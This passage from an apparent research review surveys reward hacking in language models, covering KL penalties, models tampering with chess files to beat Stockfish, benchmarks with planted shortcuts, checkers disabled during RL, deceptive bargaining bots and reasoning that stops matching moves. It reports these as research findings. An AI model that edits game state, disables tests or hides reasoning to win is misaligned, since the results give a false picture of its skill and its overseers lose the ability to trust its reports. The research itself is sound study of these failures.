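where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit, and extra comparisons help only slowly. If the constants are ignored, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons takes 1,000⁴, or a trillion. Their theory makes the strong assumption that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, but the formula also fitted their experiments closely.

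### When a KL penalty fails

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but did not improve the true score at a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

A policy's reward can change a lot even when its KL divergence is small. Suppose one answer in a million gets a score 1,000 points too high. If a policy gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000 sampling. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved more generally that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score at almost no KL divergence without improving at all. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of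 an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

The penalty works better when extreme errors are very rare and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models that seemed to have few extreme scores, but they doubt that errors are independent of quality. A reward of +1, 0 or −1 rules out this failure because no single game can earn an enormous score.

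Small changes to each action can also add up over a long episode. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated patients, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions but let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. With the best KL penalty on actions, the true score was −73,400, no better than the base policy's −72,600. A KL penalty on combinations of patient state and dose raised the score to −48,900. Games also have many turns, so a model could choose moves that each look ordinary but together lead to very unusual positions.

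A penalty strong enough to stop an exploit may also stop useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model solving coding tasks could define its own test function that always passed. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt were wrong solutions that used this trick. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the trick, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's.

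### What an exact rules engine fixes

A rules engine scores strange games as reliably as ordinary ones, so it removes the errors that Gao and colleagues measured. It can also score every new game, so a shortage of comparisons no longer limits training.

The game engine enforces the rules as its programmers wrote them, including any bugs, and the policy gets better at exploiting those bugs as it plays more games. Even if the programmers fixed every bug, winning would not be the same as doing what the designers want.

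A simple calculation shows how quickly an exploit can spread under a perfectly accurate reward. Suppose that fair play wins 60% of games, an exploit wins 95%, and the model starts by using the exploit in 1% of games. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. An exponential-weights update multiplies the probability of each strategy by exp(η × its average reward), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With η = 1, each update multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(0.95 − 0.60), or about 1.42:

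| Updates | Games using the exploit | All games won | Games won fairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 5% | 62% | 57% |
| 10 | 25% | 69% | 45% |
| 13 | 49% | 77% | 31% |
| 14 | 58% | 80% | 25% |
| 20 | 92% | 92% | 5% |

The exploit accounts for more than half of play after about 13 updates, since ln(99)/0.35 = 13.1. If the designers care only about fair wins, the model gets worse with every update while its win rate improves. If the exploit were a hundred times rarer at the start, reaching half of play would still take only about 26 updates, twice as many.

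The calculation assumes that the model chooses one strategy for a whole game, that the opponent never adapts, and that each update uses the exact average reward of each strategy. Real training estimates those averages from games the model has played. With the same step size, REINFORCE would need about 300 updates on average, because it learns about the exploit only when the model tries it. *GARDO* (2025) gives a formula by which a KL penalty of weight β would stop the exploit from spreading when its odds reached exp(0.35/β) times their starting value. For β = 0.1, the exploit would stop at 25% of play.

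If the probability of the model trying the exploit is zero, training can't raise it, because training only multiplies the existing probability by some factor. A language model gives almost every text some small probability, but an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per game would have only about a 5% chance of appearing at all in the 51,840 games of He and colleagues' Werewolves experiment.

### A visible score and a hidden one

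Researchers can measure the gap directly by building a task with two scores. The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, have an observed reward, which is used for training, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these puzzles into text tasks for language models.

In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a penalised square. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always includes it. In Boat Race, the agent gets observed reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track.

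Çağatan and Zhao first tested large models without training them on the puzzles. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 observed and 13.4 hidden points in Absent Supervisor. The prompts did not state the goal or the rewards, so a low hidden score could come from confusion as well as gaming. When the researchers told one model to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, only about half the maximum. A model could also earn a high hidden score by accident, as one did in a puzzle about accepting shutdown when it mistook the square that switches it off for an item to collect.

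They then used GRPO to train four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The two larger models show how the scores separated:

| Puzzle and model size | Observed / hidden before training | Observed / hidden after training |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50 / −56 | about 25 / 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −63 / −63 | about 40 / 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 / −23 | about 22 / 0 |
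| Boat Race, 14B | −35 / −29 | about 22 / 0 |

The 7B model's result in Absent Supervisor comes from two of three runs because the third stalled, and the 14B runs ended before training had fully converged. The smaller models followed the same pattern. In Boat Race, all four models learned to step back and forth over one arrow.

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reinforcement learning widens the gap and fails to improve hidden performance. The gap did widen, but the hidden scores in the table also rose, because the untrained models could hardly do the tasks. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, this is not reward hacking, since the trained models did better than their starting points. But a model that shuttles over one arrow has plainly missed the point of a race, even if it does better than a base policy that can barely play.

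Several remedies failed:

- A training method that compares actions taken from the same position gave the same result as GRPO in Absent Supervisor.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

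Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure to explore, arguing that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once and so never tried the safe one. The scores they report suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward when the supervisor is away, so a model that tried the safe path would learn to avoid it. In Boat Race, a larger model that completed laps earned 24 observed points, hardly more than the 22 that the trained models earned from one arrow. Better exploration or credit assignment cannot be expected to fix the problem when the exploit earns more observed reward than the intended behaviour, or almost as much.

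Too little exploration better explains the failure in Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are identical. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and incurred fewer penalties than wandering. Reaching the goal would have earned a much higher reward, and one run of the 14B model learned to reach it.

### What a success rate conceals

Even an accurate reward for success can hide a decline in the quality of individual moves. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks. They could score single actions in two of the tasks. In FrozenLake, where the player must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole, they calculated the exact value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, where the model revises a program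 over several turns, they counted the tests that each version passed.

Researchers gave the original and trained versions of Qwen3-4B the same positions and sampled 16 actions from each. The trained version's actions were better in only 42.8% of FrozenLake positions and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT positions, and their average quality was no higher than before training. Training on DeepCoder-MT raised the reward for whole episodes by 0.331, but the average score of single steps fell by 0.097.

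The trained model was much better at recovering from mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action, its next action was better than the untrained model's in about two thirds of cases. From those positions it went on to solve 51.3% of FrozenLake tasks, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model. Recovery takes time, so the advantage disappeared when they cut the number of turns. The table gives the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts:

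| Task and turn limit | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, a quarter of the turns | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| FrozenLake, all 70 turns | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT, a quarter of the turns | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepCoder-MT, all 10 turns | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |

This happens because the reward is the same whether the model makes no mistakes or makes several and repairs them, not because a reward model erred or the model exploited a bug. That may be harmless in a game with plenty of turns, but it matters when a model handles payments or changes a database, because it may be unable to undo a mistake.

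For the last column of the table, Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training and told the model how many turns it had left, without changing the reward. Short limits left less room to fix mistakes, so success depended more on getting the early steps right, and the quality of single steps no longer fell appreciably during training.

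## When do models break the rules to win?

Language models can break a game's rules during training or after it. During training, a trick that wins earns reward, so the next update makes it more common. After training, the parameters no longer change, so any cheating comes from what the model learned earlier and from the instructions and tools it has for the task. Most well-known experiments on cheating at games tested finished models, so their results are better evidence of how often models cheat than of why they do it.

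### Chess against an unbeatable opponent

In early 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, told seven language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, which plays far better than any of them. The models played black and entered their moves through a command line (Morris, 2025, *Sore loser*). The command line also let them read and change files on the computer running the game, so they could interfere with the game instead of playing it.

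TIME reported the results of hundreds of trials with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, did not try unless the researchers dropped hints. In one trial, o1-preview changed the stored position of the pieces to give itself a winning game, and its opponent resigned.

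These rates are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that developers often change their models without telling users. o1-preview cheated more often in preliminary tests, but the researchers left those results out after its rate fell. Heavy demand for R1 made its service unstable during the study, which probably lowered its success rate.

One reasoning model's cheating rate is a poor guide to the next one's, even when both come from the same company. In Palisade's tests, OpenAI's o1-preview cheated in 37% of runs and o1 in 0%. The later o3 cheated in 88%, according to *Every Model Cheats* (2026). Palisade's researchers suspected that OpenAI had tightened its safeguards before releasing o1, but they could not check this.

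### An ambiguous instruction

The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected to calling this cheating, as López reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*. Bergstrom argued that the model solved the task the researchers gave it with the moves available to it, which included rewriting the board. On this view, the researchers should have told the models to play only legal moves.

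The objection has some merit. A programmer who wants to see how Stockfish handles a lost position might edit the same file without cheating anyone. In one trial, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". This distinguishes fair play from unfair play but treats the instruction as allowing both.

But people who ask for a win at chess normally take the rules for granted, and most of the models did not tamper with the game. This is only weak evidence that these models understood the instruction better, because some may not have noticed that they could tamper. It may not matter much to a user whether a model misread the instruction or disregarded it. Either way, someone who wanted to know how well the model plays chess gets a false answer.

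Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how often a model chooses to cheat. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, described a losing game of tic-tac-toe to o1, o3-mini and R1 and asked what they would do next. The opponent could complete a line in two places, and the model could block only one. The model could make a move, quit or edit the game's files, although the files existed only in the description. When the prompt said the aim was to win, o3-mini chose to edit a file 6% of the time and the other two models never did. When the prompt said the player always finds a creative way to win, the three models chose to edit a file 63% to 81% of the time. When it said the player never considers a losing move, the models quit in more than half of the trials.

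In this study, models therefore rarely cheated when simply told to win. The high rates under the "creative" prompt are less worrying than they look, because asking for a creative way out of a hopeless position is close to asking for a trick. Malmqvist also recorded only one response, so the models could not explore the files or try an honest move first.

In January 2026, Gerson and Aditya adapted Palisade's experiment to include a legitimate way to win. Their models played chess, or tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board where four in a row wins. A model gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss. Each model first played a practice game against its strong opponent. In the official game, it could buy hints that revealed the best move.

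GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro bought hints more often when each hint deducted few points, and cheated more often as the deduction grew. When a hint deducted 11 points, so that a win with one hint would leave a score of −1, they almost never bought one. A model that only maximised points would always cheat, because cheating deducted nothing. Something therefore seems to have discouraged cheating, but Gerson and Aditya do not know whether it was a learned reluctance to cheat, doubt about whether the trick would work, or something else. They ran only 20 games at each deduction, and because they stopped a game as soon as the model bought a hint, it is also unclear how many hints an honest win would have needed.

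When no hint was available, each model cheated either almost always or almost never. An experiment where models can only cheat or lose may therefore not show how readily they would accept an honest alternative.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Palisade used a language model to judge whether each run involved cheating, and such judges make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* avoids this problem with a benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, whose shortcuts a program can detect. It adds a simulated file system to 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku, Battleship and several negotiations. The researchers planted four kinds of shortcut:

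- a file that contains the solution to a puzzle
- a bug in the game's code, which the model can read
- a file that contains the opponent's private instructions
- a file whose contents the game passes on to the opponent

A model plays a series of one or more games, with memory of the earlier ones. The hack rate is the share of series in which it uses at least one planted shortcut. The hack-free win rate is the share of games it wins among those in which it uses no planted shortcut.

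The hack-free win rate is meant to measure honest skill, but it can overstate the skill of a model that cheats when it is losing. Suppose a model would win four of ten games honestly, and it cheats in four of the six it would have lost. It then wins four of the six hack-free games, so its hack-free win rate is 67% instead of 40%.

The researchers tested 12 models, each on five series of three games per environment. Average hack rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and hack-free win rates ranged from 40% to 58%. Rates varied widely between shortcuts. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file, but it used a bug in 28% of series. Gemini 3.1 Pro used bugs in only 8% but read its opponent's instructions in 34%. Across models, using bugs was the most common shortcut, at 35%, and tampering with what the opponent sees was the least common, at 4%. Only five environments had bugs,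 so each model's bug rate is based on about 25 series, and a single series can change it by 4 percentage points.

### What makes cheating more common

In separate experiments with five of the models, the researchers made three puzzles harder in steps. They allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. For most models and puzzles, the hack rate rose with difficulty.

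*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks outside games, such as processing data and searching logs. The harder versions offered the same shortcuts, but solving them without shortcuts took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model took shortcuts more often on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although a change as small as the second could be chance. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on hard ones.

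Models generally cheated less when the prompt told them not to. In Hack-Verifiable TextArena, they cheated less when told to follow the rules, and less still when the prompt forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used a prompt that named the exact trick to avoid. This reduced cheating in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had cheated little to begin with. Some cheating remained in both studies, so ambiguous instructions explain only part of it.

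Pressure to win made little difference to how often models cheated. Hack-Verifiable TextArena promised models rewards for winning and punishment for losing, or warned that a losing model would be replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated slightly less under this pressure, which the paper could not explain.

Three models played series of ten Wordle games with a solution file hidden among the others. They often took several games to find the file, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. The paper calls hacking "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that once a model has found the file, looking up the answer takes less effort than solving the puzzle. A model that hacks once in a series is also more likely to have been inclined to cheat from the start.

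### Is reading a planted file cheating?

The benchmark records a hack as soon as a model opens the solution file, even if it doesn't use the contents. The standard prompt tells the model that it has access to the user's files, lists the tools for reading them and adds that using these tools does not count as a turn. It does not say that any file is off limits. In the easiest version of one Wordle test, the prompt also gave the location of the solution. Two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, hacked every time in that version but never when they had to search for the file, so their hacks are hardly evidence of a tendency to cheat.

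When a model triggers a bug in a game, it is clearer that it broke the rules, but it may not be clear whether it meant to. Putting a large disk on a smaller one breaks a basic rule of the Tower of Hanoi, but a weak player may do it by mistake. In Minesweeper, a careless player could trigger the planted bug by choosing a square that is already open.

The researchers argue that many of the hacks were deliberate, since some models called a bug a cheat or an exploit in their written reasoning and then used it. In one game of Wordle, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to use a bug because that would break the rules, but then looked for where the game stored the secret word. In its reasoning, it distinguished searching the files from breaking a stated rule, which is a defensible reading of the prompt.

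The hack rate is therefore a better measure of how often models take unintended shortcuts than of how dishonest they are. The rate is still useful, because a win rate that includes looked-up answers overstates a model's skill whatever the model's reasons. The cheating that continued after an explicit ban is harder to excuse, although that ban did not mention files either.

### Does reinforcement learning raise the tendency?

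None of these game experiments trained a model, so they cannot show whether training on results causes cheating. Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning gives better evidence.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, none of them a game with an opponent, in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and a program checks only that every summary is there and in the right format.

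They tested four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model had further training to reason, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. This training resembles rewarding wins because the reward depends on the result. The second model cheated more in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms (a rise from 10% to 20% would be 100%). On average, cheating rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

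The comparison has several weaknesses. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the original models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. The pair with the smallest increase, two versions of OLMo 3, also differed in their preference training, and the earlier version had already learned to imitate the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning.

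Another experiment changed only how much each model reasoned. All six models cheated more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Longer reasoning may therefore explain a small part of the effect of training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not determine how much of the rest came from exploits that training had rewarded.

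Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitation, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. But the models differ in their whole post-training, so R1-Zero may have cheated more because of its reinforcement learning or because it lacked other training that discourages cheating. Thaman therefore describes the result as an association. Reinforcement learning does not make frequent cheating inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained with it and took no shortcuts on the standard tasks.

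### Cheating learned during training

Models learn to exploit flaws in large training runs. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which covers training on tasks such as repairing software, not the game Avalon, describes 305 fixes to 114 collections of training tasks during a single run. Some tasks had leaked their answers and others were broken, so 305 is not a count of exploits. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied solutions they found in their working files, both in training and in later tests.

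Reports like these show that models cheat during training, but it takes a controlled experiment to find out what leads them to learn it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks it. The model can edit both, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the problem or disabling the check. A separate test, which doesn't affect the reward, checks whether the model solved the original puzzle. An answer counts as cheating if it earns the reward but fails this test.

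The researchers trained eight models with GRPO. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle instead. Models can therefore learn to cheat from a flawed reward without seeing any examples of cheating, as they also did in Çağatan and Zhao's text puzzles.

Training on examples of cheating made models much more likely to cheat. Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 15,599 answers from o4-mini, a stronger model, all of which had passed the check. About 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Several models that had previously resisted cheating now learned to do it during reinforcement learning, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in 96% of its final test answers. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. Imitating the winners of games carries the same risk, because a filter based only on results keeps games won by cheating.

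To test whether the examples caused the cheating, the researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 answers in which 5%, 10% or 20% involved cheating. The models trained on more cheating examples began to cheat earlier in reinforcement learning. Only the share of cheating examples varied, so this is much better evidence of cause than a comparison between finished models.

The puzzle's pass-or-fail reward resembles a win, but the puzzle has no opponent. None of these studies trained a model to win games against an opponent and then tested whether it had become more likely to tamper with the game. In the self-play and Werewolf experiments, the models could submit only text and moves, while a separate program kept the state of the game. Models trained this way cannot change the game's files, so the training cannot directly reward doing so. It can still reward any trick that works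 through legal moves or messages to other players.

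## What happens to language and reasoning when only the result counts?

When a language model plays a game, some of the text it writes isn't scored, such as its reasoning before a move or the exact wording of a message to another player. Training on results still changes this text, which may turn into a private code, shrink to a few words, or stop matching the moves that follow it.

### Why the wording is free to change

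Suppose a model sees a position x, writes some reasoning z and then makes a move y. The probability of the move is

π(y|x) = Σ_z π(z|x) π(y|x, z)

A model's probability of making a move is the probability of writing a given reasoning text times the probability of then making the move, summed over all possible texts. A reward for the result depends only on this total, so a clear argument, a string of symbols and an empty text are equally good if they lead to the same move. Messages to other players are more constrained because they have to produce the right response, but any wording that does so earns the same reward.

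A model's wording can drift even when every phrase earns the same reward. Suppose a model uses each of two phrases half the time, and both win half their games. The adjustments that REINFORCE makes after wins and losses then average zero but rarely cancel exactly. If each adjustment moves a phrase's score by 0.05, the typical net movement after 400 games is about 1 in either direction, which changes the phrase's probability from 50% to 73% or 27%. The reward does nothing to reverse this drift. If one phrase wins slightly more often, perhaps because a shorter answer leaves less room for mistakes, training steadily favours it.

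*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies models that earn a reward when a program confirms their final answer. Sullivan and Koller measured language drift as the KL divergence between human text and the model's text, including both reasoning and answer. They proved that this reward sets no upper limit on drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does, because it trains the model to match fixed examples. The proof does not show how far a real model will drift. In their experiments, reinforcement learning caused more drift than fine-tuning on tasks that the original model could not do.

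### Bots that bargained in broken English

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) is an early example, and it introduced the bargaining game that Liao and colleagues later used. Its bots were small neural networks, far simpler than current language models. A deal was worth up to 10 points to each bot. The researchers first trained the bots to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. After this training, the bots wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

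The researchers then used REINFORCE to reward the value of the deal. Each word that a bot wrote received the credit

γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

where r is the bot's score, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the dialogue and t is the word's position. They set γ to 0.95, so a word 20 places before the end got about 36% as much credit as one at the end. The formula contains nothing about English.

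When both bots learned at once, their language diverged from English. Lewis's slides about the project, *Deal of No Deal?*, show messages such as "i can i i everything else" and "balls have zero to me to me to me". *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) explains that speakers and listeners who learn together can adapt to each other in ways that suit only that pair. If an odd phrase happens to come before a good deal, training can reinforce both the phrase and the partner's response to it.

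Lewis and colleagues froze one bot after it had learned to imitate people, and trained only the other, because a frozen partner cannot learn a new code. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they made one update on the human dialogues. The trained bot's perplexity on people's messages, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

The average scores below count a failed negotiation as zero. The bot with planning simulated the rest of the conversation for several possible messages and chose the message with the best expected score.

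| Bot | Bot's score and frozen partner's | Bot's score and person's | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 and 4.2 | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 and 4.2 | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the bots' score by 1.7 points against the frozen partner but lowered it by 0.4 points against people. The trained bots tended to repeat the same demand, which worked on the frozen partner, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Training against a frozen partner had preserved the bots' English but also let them exploit that partner's weakness.

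The use of some words also changed, though the sentences stayed fluent. The bot with planning often began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. In the human dialogues, such openings usually came at the end of a negotiation and were rarely followed by more bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the bot used them because they seemed to make its offers more likely to succeed.

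The bots also pretended to want items that were worth nothing to them. In one negotiation, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the bot, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. It first asked for the books as well as the hats, then gave up the books as if this were a concession. It scored 10 and the person scored 6. The reward favours this tactic because giving up a worthless item doesn't lower the bot's score. But Lewis and colleagues do not report how often the bots did this or whether the bots that only imitated people did it too, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed.

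### Did Facebook shut the bots down?

In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down the bots after they invented their own language, and some implied that the company was alarmed. The Register ridiculed these claims in *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). Kahn interviewed Dhruv Batra, one of the original researchers, for *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026). Kahn writes that the team changed the training because a private language was useless for negotiating with people, and that the research continued.

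The documents from 2017 support this account. Facebook described both the drift and the frozen partner in its June announcement, weeks before the headlines, and the paper treats the drift as an ordinary training problem.

Kahn also describes the bots' language as an efficient shorthand, in which repeating "i" could indicate a number of items. This claim is less certain, because many of the messages in Lewis's slides end in long strings of full stops or repetitions of "to me", and the paper does not measure how much information the messages carried.

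### Keeping the language without losing the reward

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured drift with a translation game. One model translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. The first model's reward depended only on how probable the correct German translation was, given its English message. Both models could already translate before the game began. The scores below use BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

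| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| None in the game | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| Only the second model learns | 22.4 | 27.2 |
| Both models learn | 24.5 | 12.4 |
| Both learn, with a reward for probable English | 26.9 | 21.6 |
| Both learn, with rewards for probable English and for matching a picture | 27.9 | 23.7 |

Most of the improvement in German did not require drift. Training the first model too raised the German score by only 2.1 points and lowered the English score by almost 15. Lee and colleagues then rewarded English to which a separate language model assigned a high probability. Because a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning, they also rewarded messages that matched a picture of the scene. These rewards improved both scores.

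The first model had no direct incentive to end a message, so drift did not make the messages shorter here. The model tended to repeat the same token until the researchers limited the length.

*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) tested a different remedy on Deal or No Deal. One part of the model chose an abstract action, another turned it into words, and the reward changed only the first part. The average score rose from 2.65 to 7.27, and the number of different replies across the test negotiations rose from 58 to 202. Ordinary training on every word reached a slightly higher score, 7.61, but left the model with only five different replies. It had learned to insist on the hat and the ball until its simulated partner gave in, even though the researchers mixed in updates on human dialogues.

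On a second task, which included answering questions about trains, both methods succeeded in about 79% of dialogues. Perplexity rose from 4.0 to 17.1 when the reward acted on every word, but only from 4.1 to 5.2 when it acted on abstract actions.

Sullivan and Koller are more pessimistic. They proved that for any limit a designer sets on drift, a model allowed to drift further can earn more reward. They take this to suggest that keeping reasoning readable may require giving up some performance.

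The theorem does not establish this, because its measure of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose that people choose the right one of two answers 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write first. A model that writes exactly the same reasoning but errs once in a million answers has a drift of 1.06. If it errs once in a billion, its drift is 1.75. The drift grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero, even though its reasoning remains just as readable.

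Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can produce the drift. They argue that if a model paired typical human reasoning with right answers on problems people usually get wrong, it would have changed what the words mean. But the model could instead write a correct argument that people rarely find, and that argument would still be readable.

Efforts to keep a model's language readable improved its results in some experiments and lowered them in another. Lee and colleagues improved both the language and the result. Lu, Singhal and colleagues did the same in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) by periodically training a model to imitate a copy that had briefly practised the task. Both experiments used small models on narrow tasks. With DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model, discouraging it from mixing English and Chinese made its reasoning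 more readable but lowered its performance.

### Chess reasoning that does not lead to the move

A model can also write clear English that has little to do with its decision. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found this in the chess experiments introduced earlier. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on individual chess positions rather than whole games. A chess engine both checked the answers and ranked the moves, and the reward did not depend on the quality of the written reasoning.

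They compared two main kinds of fine-tuning example, each with some other chess data mixed in. "Best Move" examples gave a position and the single best move. "Best Line" examples gave the best next four to six moves, counting both sides, and the resulting change in the engine's evaluation. The table compares the two larger runs before and after reinforcement learning:

| Measure | Best Move | Best Line |
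|---|---|---|
| Chosen moves that were legal | 55% → 98% | 52% → 93% |
| Average rank of legal moves (0 = worst, 1 = best) | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.75 |
| Moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal | 48% → 83% | 48% → 88% |
| Quality of reasoning (1 to 10) | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

Both models played much better after reinforcement learning, but the Best Move model's reasoning no longer matched its moves. In one example, it discussed moving its king to f2 and activating its rooks, then played a move from b2 to b3, which it had not mentioned. Its reasoning had become more accurate about which moves were legal, so a reader who checked only the facts in the text would have thought the reasoning had improved.

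Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the reasoning on 400 positions for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness, meaning how well the final move agreed with the reasoning. The quality score in the table is the average of these scores. To check the judge, two of the paper's authors graded 96 and 73 samples without knowing which model had written them. Their faithfulness scores correlated with the judge's at 0.68 and 0.43, so the judge is useful but imprecise.

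This kind of faithfulness is also limited, because a model could choose a move and then write a justification that fits it perfectly. To find out whether the reasoning affects the move, researchers would have to alter the reasoning and see whether the move changes.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues tentatively suggest that training on lines teaches a model how positions develop and how good they are, knowledge it can use in its written reasoning. Training on single moves may instead teach it to play well without being able to explain its moves, so it writes a rationalisation for a move it would have made anyway. This would explain why the moves improved while the reasoning did not, but the experiment does not test it directly.

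The advantage of lines was also less clear in smaller runs. With a quarter as much fine-tuning data, the quality score fell from 4.7 to 3.1 for the Best Line mixture and from 4.7 to 2.4 for the Best Move mixture. In the larger runs, the strongest model also wrote readable reasoning. It trained first on single moves and then on lines, and its quality score ended at 4.8.

### The Assassin that stopped talking

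In Avalon, a good player called Merlin knows who most or all of the evil players are. After the good team completes enough missions, the evil team can still win if its Assassin correctly identifies Merlin. Zhang and colleagues had earlier trained the model on wins alone while rotating it through different roles. They repeated this training with the role fixed, comparing the Assassin with three other roles. Only the model trained as the Assassin improved clearly and steadily.

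As the reward of the model playing the Assassin rose, its responses quickly got shorter. It often wrote only brief agreement during missions and votes, then made its important decision at the end, when it named Merlin. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of its earlier messages had done little to help it win. The other players were fixed models that could not learn to suspect a player who merely agreed with everyone, but human players might identify the Assassin from this behavior.

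Rewarding results can also make messages longer. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a player for steering votes towards a target of its choice. Responses became longer in all four runs with one 7-billion-parameter model, while other models improved with little change in length. Training favoured long messages when they helped persuade other players and short ones when talking gained nothing.

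### When does the missing text matter?

Shortening a model's text does no harm if nobody needs the missing part and the model performs just as well without it. For example, if a chess engine checks every move, a player may not need a written explanation. The win rate in training is a poor test of whether the text can be dropped, because the model may still need written reasoning for other tasks. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, thinking collapse came with a large fall in mathematics scores.

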